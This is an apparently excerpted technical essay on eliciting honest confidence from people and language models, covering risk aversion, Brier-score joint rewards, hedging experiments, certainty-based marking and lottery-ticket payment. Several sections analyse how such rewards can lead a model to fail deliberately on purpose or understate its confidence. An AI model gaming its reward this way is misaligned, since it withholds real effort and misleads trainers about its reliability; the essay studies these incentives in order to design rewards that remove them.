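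The guessing game also meets this condition, but with a tie at zero confidence. Guessing B after choosing A amounts to stating zero confidence in A, and a match and a mismatch then both yield x. The joint reward has the same tie at q = 0. An agent with the utility −exp(−x) never states exactly 0 unless p is 0, so it strictly prefers the better answer. But an agent that considers only its worst possible reward would always state 0, and would then be indifferent between its best answer and an obviously wrong one such as "banana".

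The calculation also assumes that every output is marked right or wrong. Suppose the trainer instead gives a guaranteed 0.2 points for "I don't know". A risk-neutral agent then answers whenever p² exceeds 0.2 (p above about 0.45). The risk-averse agent from the table answers only when p is above 0.55, or above 0.63 if it must report its confidence honestly. Being able to hedge therefore leads it to attempt some questions it would otherwise decline, like the insured player in the trust game.

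Risk aversion makes the problem worse when a reward already favours deliberate failure. With a Brier penalty of weight 2, an agent prefers "banana" to its best answer when the probability that the answer is correct falls below 0.5. For the risk-averse agent, that threshold rises to about 0.6, so it gives up on more questions. It also understates its confidence in the answers it does attempt.

### Larger payments, bonuses and side bets

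Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, work out how risk aversion distorts reports under every proper score for an event with two outcomes. They begin with scores that, like the Brier score, pay the same for either outcome at a report of one half. Under these scores, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability closer to one half than their true belief, and a more risk-averse forecaster moves further toward one half. They then vary the size of the payments, the forecaster's stake in the event, and the opportunity to bet on it.

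Many experimenters pay small amounts for forecasts in the hope of reducing the distortion. Armantier and Treich show that small payments may increase it instead. Larger payments make the forecaster richer, which may make the risk easier to accept, but they also widen the gap between the two outcomes. The stronger effect depends on relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how strongly someone dislikes gambles in proportion to their income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, larger payments push reports closer to one half. If it is constant, they have no effect, and if it falls, they make reports more accurate.

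For the utility −exp(−x), relative risk aversion rises with x, so the best report depends on the scale of the joint reward. At p = 0.7, the best report is 0.47 at the original scale, 0.67 if the trainer divides that reward by ten, and 0.14 if the trainer multiplies it by ten.

A stake is money that the forecaster gains or loses depending on the event, apart from the score. Armantier and Treich prove that a bonus paid if the event happens lowers a risk-averse forecaster's report. The bonus already makes the forecaster better off if the event happens, so a lower report moves some money to the other outcome. If the bonus is half the maximum Brier payment, the best report matches the forecaster's belief only when that belief is 0%, 25% or 100%. It is too high for beliefs between 0% and 25%, and too low for beliefs between 25% and 100%. If the bonus is at least as large as the maximum payment,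 the best report is too low for every belief between 0% and 100%.

The mark for correctness in a joint reward is a stake of this kind. Apart from the scale of the payments, adding 1 point for a right answer to a Brier penalty of weight k is the same as adding a bonus of 1/k to the ordinary Brier score. At weight 1, the bonus equals the maximum Brier payment, so a risk-averse agent understates its confidence at every p. At weight 2, the bonus is half the maximum payment. An honest report below 25% then earns more if the answer is wrong than if it is right, so the agent overstates its confidence in that range.

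A side bet can distort reports even more. Suppose the forecaster has some money to bet on the event, and each unit bet wins b units if the event happens. Armantier and Treich prove that if a risk-averse forecaster bets some but not all of the money, the stated probability is 1/(1 + b), whatever the true belief. At even odds (b = 1), this is 50%.

Treating the bet and the score as two ways to buy shares that pay 1 if the event happens explains the result. Shares bought through the bet have a fixed price of 1/(1 + b), while the price through the score rises with the stated probability and always equals it. A forecaster who wants more shares buys through the score until its price reaches that of the bet, then buys through the bet until the betting money runs out. The stated probability rises again only after that. With the utility −exp(−x), even odds and betting money worth half the maximum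 score, every true probability from 0.5 to 0.73 leads to a report of exactly 0.5. A trainer who let a model stake extra points on its answer, as some quizzes do, would create the same opportunity.

### The dice experiment in Burkina Faso

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou in June 2009 with 301 current and former university students. Each student considered 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the student picked one of 149 options, each with one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the Brier score, so each option corresponded to a stated probability, but the instructions presented the task as a choice between payments. At the end, the experimenters drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid the students for it.

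The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about 9 dollars. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. A third saw the same large payments but knew they were imaginary and that everyone would receive a flat fee. Two groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The last two had 2,000 francs to bet on each event, and a winning bet paid back two or four times the stake.

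Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. The table shows where each curve crosses the line of honest reporting and the reports it implies for two of the simplest events.

| Group | Predicted crossing | Fitted crossing | Report for a 15% event | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 48% | 23% | 84% |
| Payments ten times larger | 50% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
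| Imaginary payments | 50% | 50% | 18% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 43% | 25% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | None | 39% | 26% | 74% |
| Winning bet pays double | 50% | 49% | 30% | 78% |
| Winning bet pays four times | 25% | 40% | 27% | 73% |

Larger payments pushed reports strongly towards one half, which suggests that the students' relative risk aversion rose with income. Imaginary payments led to less distorted but noisier reports. Students offered imaginary payments put neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times per set of ten simple events, compared with 1.1 times in the control group.

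As predicted, the bonuses led students to report lower probabilities for likely events than the control group did, and the larger bonus lowered reports more. Students in both betting groups also tended to bet more on likely events, using the score as insurance for the bet. The theory predicts that reports settle at a single value, but theirs never did. On average, they also bet something on very unlikely events and kept some money back on very likely ones.

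Risk aversion explains reports for unlikely events poorly. An exponential utility function chosen to match the control group's report for a 90% event predicts a report of 79% with the small bonus, the same as the fitted curve. With the large bonus, it predicts 60%, while the curve gives 74%. For a 15% event with the large bonus, it predicts 7%, while the curve gives 26%. Any degree of risk aversion should have put that report below 15%.

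Something besides utility must therefore have drawn the students' reports towards one half. Some events had the same probabilities as the simple ones but were harder to work out, because they depended on the sum of the dice or also involved a coin toss. Reports for these events were closer to one half. In the control group, the fitted curve has a slope at the crossing of 0.74 for simple events, 0.56 for events with a coin toss and 0.49 for sums. Honest reporting would give a slope of 1. Utility can't explain the differences between events, because the payments and probabilities were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that the students treated complicated probabilities as if they were unknown and disliked the uncertainty. The students may also have miscalculated.

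Comparing the bonus groups with the control group is more informative about joint rewards, because only the bonus differs. The two bonuses correspond to Brier weights of 2 and 0.5, and the usual joint reward, with weight 1, lies between them. If people responded to that reward in the same way, they would state roughly 74% to 79% for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, 5 to 10 points lower than under the Brier score alone.

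### When the size of the stake is unknown

A forecaster may also have a stake in the event outside the experiment. Bruno de Finetti argued that if the payments for a forecast are small enough, the curvature of utility hardly matters. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that for this to hold, the forecaster's other wealth must also be independent of the event.

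*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to learn an expert's probability for an event. If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three give the expert's true probability. If utility is curved but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still do, and the probabilities from the other two methods approach the true one as their payments shrink to zero. If utility is curved and the expert has an outside stake, all three can fail.

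A trainer who tries to reduce hedging by making the Brier term smaller can make it slightly worse. With the utility −exp(−x) and p = 0.7, the best report is 0.47 when the Brier term has weight 1. As the weight falls towards zero, the best report moves further from 0.7, to 0.46, because a correct answer still earns a full point. Shrinking the whole reward would bring the report back towards 0.7, because it would also shrink the reward for a correct answer.

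Some methods infer a probability from someone's marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which they would trade a little money in one outcome for a little in the other. According to Armantier and Treich, Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no such method can reliably recover true beliefs if the experimenter can't observe the person's stake. This holds even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

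People with different beliefs can give the same report if their stakes also differ. Suppose the score is tiny and the experimenter knows that utility is −exp(−x). A report of 0.46 could come from someone with p = 0.46 and no stake, from someone with p = 0.5 who gains 0.15 points if the event happens, or from someone with p = 0.7 who gains a full point if it happens. The true odds multiplied by the ratio of marginal utilities are the same in all three cases. Repeating the question with another tiny score gives the same product, so it does not distinguish between them.

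The stake can also be something other than money. Blanco and colleagues repeat Karni's example of a surgeon who gives an opinion on the likely outcome of an operation and worries about their reputation. The surgeon may value money differently depending on how the operation ends. Economists call such preferences state-dependent.

Later work avoids the impossibility result by adding assumptions. Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) gives two kinds of procedure for people who maximise expected utility. One relies on utility having a limit, and the other first infers the hidden stake from the person's earlier choices. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) presents a design for cases like the surgeon's. The impossibility result therefore applies only to a class of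 methods that includes ordinary scoring rules.

The result matters little in the simplest form of model training, because the trainer sets f and g and so knows the stake. If the trainer also knew the agent's utility, they could invert the formula for the odds to recover p from q. A similar correction exists for prediction markets that pay by scoring rule, but Karimi and Dimitrov point out in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”* that it requires screening traders for their attitudes to risk, which isn't always possible.

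A trainer may be able to correct for hedging without knowing the agent's utility function. Armantier and Treich prove that a risk-averse forecaster's best report rises with the true probability, with or without a fixed stake. An agent that hedges therefore still ranks its answers correctly by their chance of being right. If 70% of the answers it gives at a stated confidence of 0.47 are right, the trainer can show users 70% instead. The trainer has to keep this correction out of the reward, because an agent scored on the corrected number would lower its stated confidence until the corrected number was 0.47.

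The correction also depends on the conditions under which the trainer measured it, because the best report changes with the reward's scale and with the stake. Many training rewards include other terms, such as a score for how much people like the answer, and right answers may score higher on these too. If each right answer earns a fixed extra half point, the best report at p = 0.7 falls from 0.47 to 0.39 for the agent with utility −exp(−x). The trainer could tell from graded answers that the stated confidence had become too low, but not whether the agent was insuring itself against a larger stake or had become worse at judging its own answers.

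## How people behave when both an answer and a belief are paid

In Armantier and Treich's experiment, dice determined every event, so the students had no answer to choose. An experiment that pays people for both a decision and a belief about its outcome is a closer parallel to a joint reward.

### A dilemma with no sign of hedging

Blanco and colleagues ran two such experiments. In each, they paid some people for both tasks and others for only one, chosen at random at the end. When only one task counts, a gain on the other can't make up for a loss, so only the people paid for both had a reason to hedge. They doubled the exchange rate for people paid for one task to keep average earnings equal.

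Sixty students in London played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If she defects, both players get 10 points. If she cooperates, her partner can cooperate too, which gives them 14 each, or defect, which gives him 17 and her 7. Cooperating earns her more on average if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 3/7. Each student first chose a move as the partner, then guessed how many of the nine others in the room had cooperated in that role, and finally chose what to do as the first mover. A perfect guess earned 15 points, and the points lost for a wrong guess grew with the square of the error.

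A first mover who cooperates does badly if few others do, so a low guess would insure her. Hedging should therefore lead to more cooperation, lower guesses among those who cooperate, or both. Blanco and colleagues found neither effect. Of the 30 students paid for both tasks, 16 cooperated, as did 17 of the 30 paid for one (p = 0.999). The cooperators' guesses averaged 6.13 when both tasks were paid and 6.18 when one was (p = 0.566). Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although 8 of the 30 students with two payments said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk within the guessing task.

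With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The margin of error is about 25 percentage points for the difference in cooperation and about 1.1 players for the difference in guesses. The incentive to hedge was also weak. The researchers calculated that a moderately risk-averse player would hedge only over a narrow range of beliefs.

Blanco and colleagues first reported this experiment in a 2008 working paper, along with a version that framed the choice as a financial investment. They found no hedging in either version and concluded that it was not a serious concern in experiments of this kind. Their 2010 paper is less reassuring because it adds a game in which the hedge is easy to see.

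### A game with an obvious hedge

The new game is a variant of the guessing game described earlier, in which two players win by choosing differently. If they do, the one who chose X gets 16 points and the one who chose Y gets 14. If they choose the same, both get nothing. Each player also guesses the other's choice and rates their confidence on a five-step scale. A guess made with the highest confidence earns 15 points if right and nothing if wrong.

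A player paid for both her choice and her guess about the other player's choice can hedge by choosing X and guessing "strongly X". She then earns 15 points from her guess if the other player chooses X, or 16 from her choice if the other player chooses Y. If she instead chooses Y and guesses "strongly X", she earns 29 points if the other player chooses X and nothing otherwise. When she thinks the other player has a 60% chance of choosing X, hedging averages 15.4 points and the riskier option averages 17.4, so hedging lowers her expected earnings by 2 points.

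Blanco and colleagues ran this game with students in Copenhagen, paying 40 of them for both tasks and 74 for only one. Forty-eight of the 74 also read a paragraph explaining that earnings on one task couldn't make up for losses on the other. The paragraph made little difference, so the table combines all 74.

| | Paid for both tasks | Paid for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 74 |
| Made a full-strength guess that insured their choice | 13 (33%) | 12 (16%) |
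| Explained the hedge in writing | 15 (38%) | 2 (3%) |
| Did both | 11 (28%) | 0 |

The difference in choices is borderline significant (p = 0.058 on Fisher's exact test and 0.048 on the more powerful Boschloo test). The difference in written explanations is much clearer (p < 0.001 on both). Based on the choices alone, we can estimate that about 16% of the students hedged because they were paid twice. The estimate based on the explanations is 28%.

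Some students explained the hedge but did not use it. A few said they preferred the riskier, higher payoff. Others thought that most people would hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed "strongly X" to win 29 points. These students reported their beliefs truthfully, but paying for both tasks had changed what they believed. If as many people do this as hedge, the shares choosing X and Y barely change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the second payment had no effect.

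Twelve students made hedging-like choices even when paid for only one task, so their choices need another explanation. Most seem to have been confused or to have picked at random, because the other player's choice was very hard to predict. But four of the students paid for one task understood the rules and still wanted to be right on exactly one task, whatever the other player did, which gave them a known 50% chance of winning something. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these four disliked relying on a probability they couldn't judge, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Six people in further versions of the game gave the same reason.

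One of those versions offered a safe guess alongside the hedge. Many people took the safe guess, although the hedge was better for a risk-averse player, and hedging almost disappeared. People seem to stop looking for ways to reduce risk once they find an easy one, so calculating the best hedge can be a poor way to predict what they do.

A joint reward resembles the coordination game more than the dilemma, because the stated confidence is about the same event that determines the reward for the answer. In the dilemma, players guessed about nine people, only one of whom was their partner, so a low guess was a poor hedge. The students in both games played only once, without feedback, whereas a model in training is rewarded for thousands of answers and can drift towards confidence reports that earn more reward, even if the opportunity to hedge goes unnoticed.

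### Betting on oneself

In these games, people state beliefs about someone else's choice, whereas a model states its confidence in its own answer. Experiments on people's beliefs about their own performance often use a method called matching probabilities. Suppose someone says she has a 70% chance of success. The experimenter draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is 70 or less, she wins a prize only if she succeeds. If it is higher, say 85, she has an 85% chance of winning the same prize, however she performs.

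This method turns out to be the usual joint reward in another form. With stated confidence q and success probability p, her chance of winning is

qp + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ + ½(2qp − q²).

The last bracket is the expected value of c − (q − c)², so the two schemes reward the same answers and reports. If she reports honestly, her chance of winning rises from 50% when she is sure to fail to 100% when she is sure to succeed. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she either wins the single prize or doesn't, so any distortion must come from something other than hedging.

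Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, found a large effect. They showed 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich three sample questions from a logic quiz, then asked for their chance of scoring in the top half. Half of the students faced the standard method, which compares a bet on the quiz with a random draw. For the rest, the quiz bet was compared with another bet on their own skill, which paid only if they had succeeded in a randomly chosen round of an earlier memory task. Under both methods, someone who cares only about money does best by reporting honestly.

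Students using the standard method stated an average chance of 64.2%, compared with 54.5% for the others. The researchers conclude that people like to win through their own performance, and that the students raised their reports by about 18% to make such a win more likely. Since an unbiased group should average 50%, at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence under the standard method was deliberate overstatement. This reading assumes that a success in the memory task, which was already over, was as satisfying as one in the quiz. If it was less satisfying, the true effect is larger.

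A second experiment, with 196 students, tested how people feel about profiting from a poor result. After a quiz, some students could bet on having placed in the top half and others on the bottom half. Their reports implied almost the same average chance of being in the top half, 66.2% and 67.9%. If people enjoyed winning on a good result and were indifferent to winning on a bad one, the implied chance should have been higher among those betting on the top half. Benoît and colleagues infer that people dislike being paid for doing badly about as much as they like being paid for doing well. As they acknowledge, people who care only about money could also produce this result, so the inference depends on the earlier experiment.

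When people are paid money for both an answer and a stated belief, their taste for winning by skill raises the confidence they report, while risk aversion leads them to hedge by lowering it. If the taste for skill raised reports by 18%, someone who is 70% sure would state about 82% before any hedging. An accurate average report could therefore result from two errors that cancel out. A language model has no obvious reason to share this human taste, so a trainer shouldn't count on it to offset hedging.

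Despite this bias, matching probabilities compares well with other methods. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2014) compared it with a simple rating and a quadratic score on a perceptual task. Matching probabilities came closest to the confidence each person should have had, as estimated from their performance. *In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud) judged methods by how well stated confidence predicted success in a cognitive and a perceptual task. It measured both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers still choose matching probabilities for its results on both measures, as in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, where people judged which of two circles held more dots.

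### Do people fail on purpose?

Some experimenters score people by the Brier rule alone, the same reward that led language models to stop answering correctly. In *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms*, participants judged which of two squares held more dots, stated their confidence, and earned 100 × [1 − (c − q)²] points.

But a question with two options gives people no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Someone who is 80% sure of the left-hand square, picks it and states 80% expects 84 points. She also expects 84 if she picks the right-hand square and states 20%, because the expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p), is the same for 0.8 and 0.2. Deliberate failure raises the expected score only when some answer is more certain to be wrong than the best answer is to be right, which is common with open questions but impossible with two options. Good behaviour on two-option tasks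 is therefore no evidence that a Brier-only reward is safe for a model that writes free text.

Forecasts of one's own score are a better test, since anyone can lower their score to match a forecast by working less. In *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance*, Clark and Friesen (2009) paid people for accurate forecasts of their results in two unfamiliar tasks. The forecasts were mostly accurate or too low, and they found no evidence that a modest quadratic payment for accuracy led people to adjust their performance to fit their forecasts. In *Overconfidence: the roles of gender, public observability and incentives*, paying for correct predictions raised people's forecasts by about 24% and their performance by about 8%. Performance should have fallen if people had worked less to make their forecasts come true.

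*Honest Lies* describes an experiment in which fulfilling a forecast was even easier. People predicted die rolls, reported the rolls themselves, and earned money under a proper scoring rule. They could have made an extreme prediction and then reported rolls to match. Many lied about the rolls, but few biased their predictions to profit from the lie, and 95% gave up some money to appear honest.

People in these experiments seem to have motives besides money, such as wanting to do well or to look honest. Similar motives can restrain a model trained on a reward only if earlier training instilled them, and further training can weaken them if they lower the reward.

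### Three levels of certainty

Medical students in London have practised and taken exams under a scheme that rewards both their answers and their confidence. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (Gardner-Medwin, 1995) describes the scheme, now called certainty-based marking. After each answer, the student picks a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark at success probability p |
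|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 |

Level 2 beats level 1 when 4p − 2 exceeds p, that is, when p is above 2/3. Level 3 beats level 2 when 9p − 6 exceeds 4p − 2, that is, when p is above 0.8. A student who wants the highest average mark should therefore use level 1 when p is below 2/3, level 2 when it is between 2/3 and 0.8, and level 3 when it is higher. A blank answer earns 0, so even a wild guess at level 1 is better on average.

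A right answer earns 1, 4 or 9 marks more than a wrong one, depending on the confidence level, so no student can raise their average by giving an answer they think is less likely to be right. In terms of shares, the student starts with one free share in the answer and can buy three more for 2/3 of a mark each, then another five for 0.8 of a mark each.

Small changes to the marks can remove the scheme's incentive to report confidence honestly. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, a survey of ten years' use, Gardner-Medwin discusses a version used elsewhere in which a right answer at confidence level 1, 2 or 3 earns that number of marks and a wrong answer loses the same number. If the student's chance of being right is p, the average mark at level C is C(2p − 1). Level 3 is therefore best when p is above 50%, and leaving the question blank is best when p is below 50%. Students who honestly chose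 level 1 or 2 would score lower than classmates who always claimed to be sure.

### How students used the scheme

The 1995 data come from 107 practice sessions on true-or-false questions in physiology. Students got 56%, 71% and 83% of answers right at confidence levels 1, 2 and 3. A student who is less than 50% sure of one option can switch to the other, so level 1 is the best choice for a student who is 50% to 67% sure. All three results fall in the range for their level, and Gardner-Medwin concludes that students were well calibrated on average.

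Errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, though. If students had used level 3 only for answers with p above 0.8, and many of those answers were nearly certain, they should have got well over 80% of them right. Their 83% average could include some answers with a 95% chance of being right and others with a 70% chance. In four sessions, the share of level 3 answers that were right was so far below 80% that chance is an unlikely explanation.

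The university later used the scheme in exams, after students had practised with feedback. Gardner-Medwin reports that students were more cautious with level 3 in exams than in practice. In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006), he examined 17 exams, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true-or-false questions. He calculated how much each student would have gained if every group of answers had been given the confidence level that suited its share of right answers. The gain exceeded 2% because of underconfidence on 18% of papers, and because of overconfidence on only 3.1%.

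Hedging would produce this pattern. For a student who values an even chance of 0 or 10 marks the same as a certain 3.8 (utility −exp(−x/10)), the switching points rise from 67% and 80% to about 72% and 89%. But students may also have been better prepared for exams than they realised, and we can't tell from the marks whether a student was hedging or underestimating their own knowledge.

Critics have worried that the scheme might penalise cautious students, and women in particular. Gardner-Medwin compared 190 women and 141 men and found no significant difference in the share of right answers at each certainty level, in practice or in exams. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* found in a natural experiment that ordinary negative marking disadvantaged female students, which the study attributes to differences in risk aversion. The results may differ because a cautious student under negative marking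 leaves the question blank and gets no marks, while certainty-based marking offers a level with no penalty. Practice with the scheme may also have helped.

Including certainty also made the exam marks slightly more informative. Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd and even questions and tested how well students' results on one half predicted the number of right answers on the other. The correlation was 0.829 using certainty-based marks and 0.814 using the number of right answers. The scores in this comparison included upward adjustments, averaging 1.2%, for students who had chosen the wrong certainty levels.

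### The same marks for a language model

The arithmetic of certainty-based marking applies to models as much as to students, and one advantage over correctness plus Brier is that its three levels give a model more reason to work on very hard questions. Below the first switching point, the average mark for honest reporting rises with p at a rate of 1, however hard the question is. That is a third of its average rate over the whole range. Under correctness plus Brier, the rate is only a fifth of the average at p = 0.1 and a fiftieth at p = 0.01.

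A drawback of this scheme is that level 1 reveals very little about confidence. It covers probabilities from 50% to 67% on a true-or-false question, but from 0% to 67% on an open one. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 6, which lowers the switching points to 50% and 75%. A trainer who needs to tell a 5% answer from a 45% one would have to add more levels at the bottom.

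The students' good calibration is harder to carry over to a model, because the students knew the marking scheme and could practise before the exam. Tan and colleagues' Qwen model, by contrast, began reinforcement learning on DeepMath with 16% accuracy and 93% average confidence. At level 3, these answers would average 9 × 0.16 − 6 = −4.56 marks. At level 1, they would average 0.16, while replying "Unknown" would earn 0. Attempts at level 1 score highest, but training might make "Unknown" common before the model learns to use level 1 for its attempts. A trainer could reduce this risk by first training the model's confidence on fixed answers, much as the students practised before their marks counted.

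## Paying for one randomly chosen task

Random-task payment is meant to prevent hedging. The experimenter picks one task at random at the end and pays only for that one, as Blanco and colleagues did with their comparison groups.

In their guessing game, a player who is paid for both tasks can guarantee exactly one prize by choosing A and guessing B. If a coin flip decides which task is paid, the same decisions win only half the time. Choosing A and guessing A wins with probability p, the probability she assigns to the other player choosing A. When p is above one half, choosing A and guessing A gives her a better chance of the same prize, so she should do that however much she dislikes risk.

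### When a random draw brings out true choices

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers (2016), in *Incentives in Experiments*, ask which payment schemes lead people to make the same choice in each task as they would if it were the only task. The answer depends on what we assume about people's preferences over combinations of payments. If we assume nothing, only an experiment with a single task is sure to work.

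*Incentive Compatible Experiments*, a lecture by Healy, shows the problem with paying for every task. Suppose one task offers a left shoe or an apple, and another offers a right shoe or a banana. Someone who prefers fruit to a single shoe would choose the apple and the banana if each task stood alone. If both tasks count, she may choose the shoes, because together they make a pair. Paying for every task therefore requires assuming "no complementarities at the top", which means that a person's favourite items together make up her favourite bundle. Hedging violates this assumption, because a false guess has little value by itself but insures the player against her choice turning out badly.

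Random-task payment instead needs monotonicity, the assumption that people never choose a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if its outcome is at least as good for every draw and better for at least one. Suppose a person chooses truthfully in every task except the third. Compared with choosing truthfully throughout, she gets something she likes less if the draw picks the third task, and the same thing if it picks any other. Choosing truthfully throughout therefore dominates. Healy and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity alone, random-task payment is the only scheme that works, apart from small variations such as a draw that sometimes pays a fixed prize instead.

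In a survey from 2011 that Healy cites, 56% of experiments paid for every decision and 25% paid for one at random.

### Objections to the random draw

Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, gave examples in which random-task payment fails for people who don't maximise expected utility. Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If the first choice is one of four tasks and the others pay nothing, random-task payment turns it into a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Someone with these preferences then picks the $40 gamble, although they would take the sure $30 if it were the only task.

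The example works only if she multiplies the probabilities of the lottery's two stages. Someone who treats each task separately still takes the $30. Healy replies that the known counterexamples all require someone who both multiplies the probabilities and departs from expected utility. He cites a 2007 study by Yoram Halevy in which the people who multiplied the probabilities were expected-utility maximisers.

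Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, raises a similar worry. Healy and Sam Stelnicki tested it with two jars, one with known odds of red and blue and the other with unknown odds. One task offered a choice between $2.00 for drawing red from the known jar and $2.10 for drawing red from the unknown jar. The other task offered the same choice for blue. A person who dislikes unknown odds might choose the known jar in either task alone. But if only one task, chosen at random, pays, then choosing the unknown jar in both gives her an even chance of winning whichever colour comes out.

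About 15% of participants chose the unknown jar twice. The experimenters also paid participants to state a range for their chance of winning, and a hedger should have said exactly 50%. Only about 15% of those who chose the unknown jar twice said this, or 2% of all participants. Healy therefore doesn't regard ambiguity hedging as a serious concern, although four of Blanco and colleagues' students reported a motive of this kind.

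How experimenters display the tasks seems to matter more. Alexander Brown and Healy showed people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In row 14, 70% took the riskier gamble when only that row counted for payment, but 52% did when any row could count. This violates monotonicity. When each choice appeared on its own screen and in random order, 56% took the riskier gamble when only that choice counted and 59% when any could. Healy recommends separating the decisions.

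A random draw also weakens the incentive to report each probability accurately. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), each participant made 30 guesses and was paid for two. Misstating a probability by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point if that guess was paid, so the expected cost was about half a cent. The weaker incentive doesn't change which report is best for an expected-utility maximiser, but it reduces the expected loss from a careless report. The experimenter can raise the prizes to compensate, as Blanco and colleagues did, but a risk-averse person may then distort their report more.

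### A coin toss between an answer and its confidence

The result on random-task payment assumes that the tasks are fixed in advance. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, point out that this assumption fails when a person chooses an answer and then states a belief about it, because her answer determines which event she forecasts in the second task. She may choose a worse answer to get a forecast that pays better, and monotonicity doesn't rule this out.

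We can see the effect by using a fair coin to choose which part of the usual joint reward the agent receives. On heads, the agent gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On tails, it loses the Brier penalty, (q − c)². A risk-neutral agent earns half the joint reward on average, so its best answer and best report stay the same. The table gives our calculation for the risk-averse agent with utility u(x) = −exp(−x). If the agent deliberately gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports a confidence of 0, its utility is −1.00 under both schemes.

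| Success probability p | Best report, parts summed | Best report, coin toss | Utility of trying, parts summed | Utility of trying, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.94 | −1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.85 | −0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −0.72 | −0.90 |

At p = 0.7, paying for only one task, chosen by a coin flip, raises the reported confidence from 0.47 to 0.64. The report stays below 0.7 because risk aversion still pulls it towards one half under the Brier penalty. Doubling both payments to make up for paying only one lowers the report to 0.61.

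The coin flip does more harm to the answer, because it can make the agent prefer to fail deliberately. If the agent's best answer has a probability p = 0.3 of being right, the answer task has an average utility of −0.81 and the confidence task −1.25, so trying has an average utility of −1.03. Deliberate failure has a utility of −1.00. The agent prefers deliberate failure whenever p is below about 0.45, whereas it never did when the reward was the sum of the two parts.

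Suppose an agent tries its best but states a confidence of 0. Under the summed reward, a right answer earns 1 point and loses 1 point, so the agent gets 0 whether it is right or wrong. Trying therefore doesn't lower its reward, and it can get more than 0 by stating a better confidence. Under the coin toss, a right answer at confidence 0 has an even chance of gaining or losing a point, while a wrong answer always gets 0. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain 0. The coin toss prevents hedging, but it also stops the point for correctness from offsetting the confidence penalty.

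The advantage of deliberate failure depends on the baseline of the confidence payment. Suppose tails pays 1 − (q − c)² instead, so that both tasks pay between 0 and 1, as they might in an experiment where nobody can lose money. At confidence 0, a right answer then pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and a wrong answer pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. These are the same gamble, so failing has no advantage. At p = 0.3, trying is worth −0.63 and deliberate failure −0.68.

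The repair works for any expected-utility agent that prefers more to less. At the same stated confidence, a right answer pays a full point more than a wrong one on heads. On tails, the wrong answer may pay more, but both payments lie between 0 and 1, so its advantage in utility can't exceed the utility difference between 0 points and 1 point. The answer more likely to be right is therefore at least as good at every stated confidence. The extra point doesn't correct the reported confidence, however, which stays at 0.64 for p = 0.7 under this utility function.

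### Paying in lottery tickets

Lottery-ticket payment removes the remaining distortion by turning points into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, its expected utility rises linearly with its chance of winning, whatever the shape of its utility function. The agent therefore maximises that chance.

Pęski and Stewart trace the idea to Cedric Smith in 1961. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave it the form many experiments now use. The experimenter computes the forecaster's error, draws a random number and pays the prize if the error is smaller than the number. If the error is squared and the number is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, someone who states 70% for an event that happens has an error of 0.09 and a 91% chance of winning. The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, adds that the method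 can work even for people who don't maximise expected utility.

Paying only the Brier part this way would still favour deliberate failure. The trainer should instead pay out the whole joint reward. It runs from −1 to 1, so let the chance of winning be

½[1 + c − (q − c)²].

For an answer with success probability p, the average chance is

½ + ½[p² − (q − p)²].

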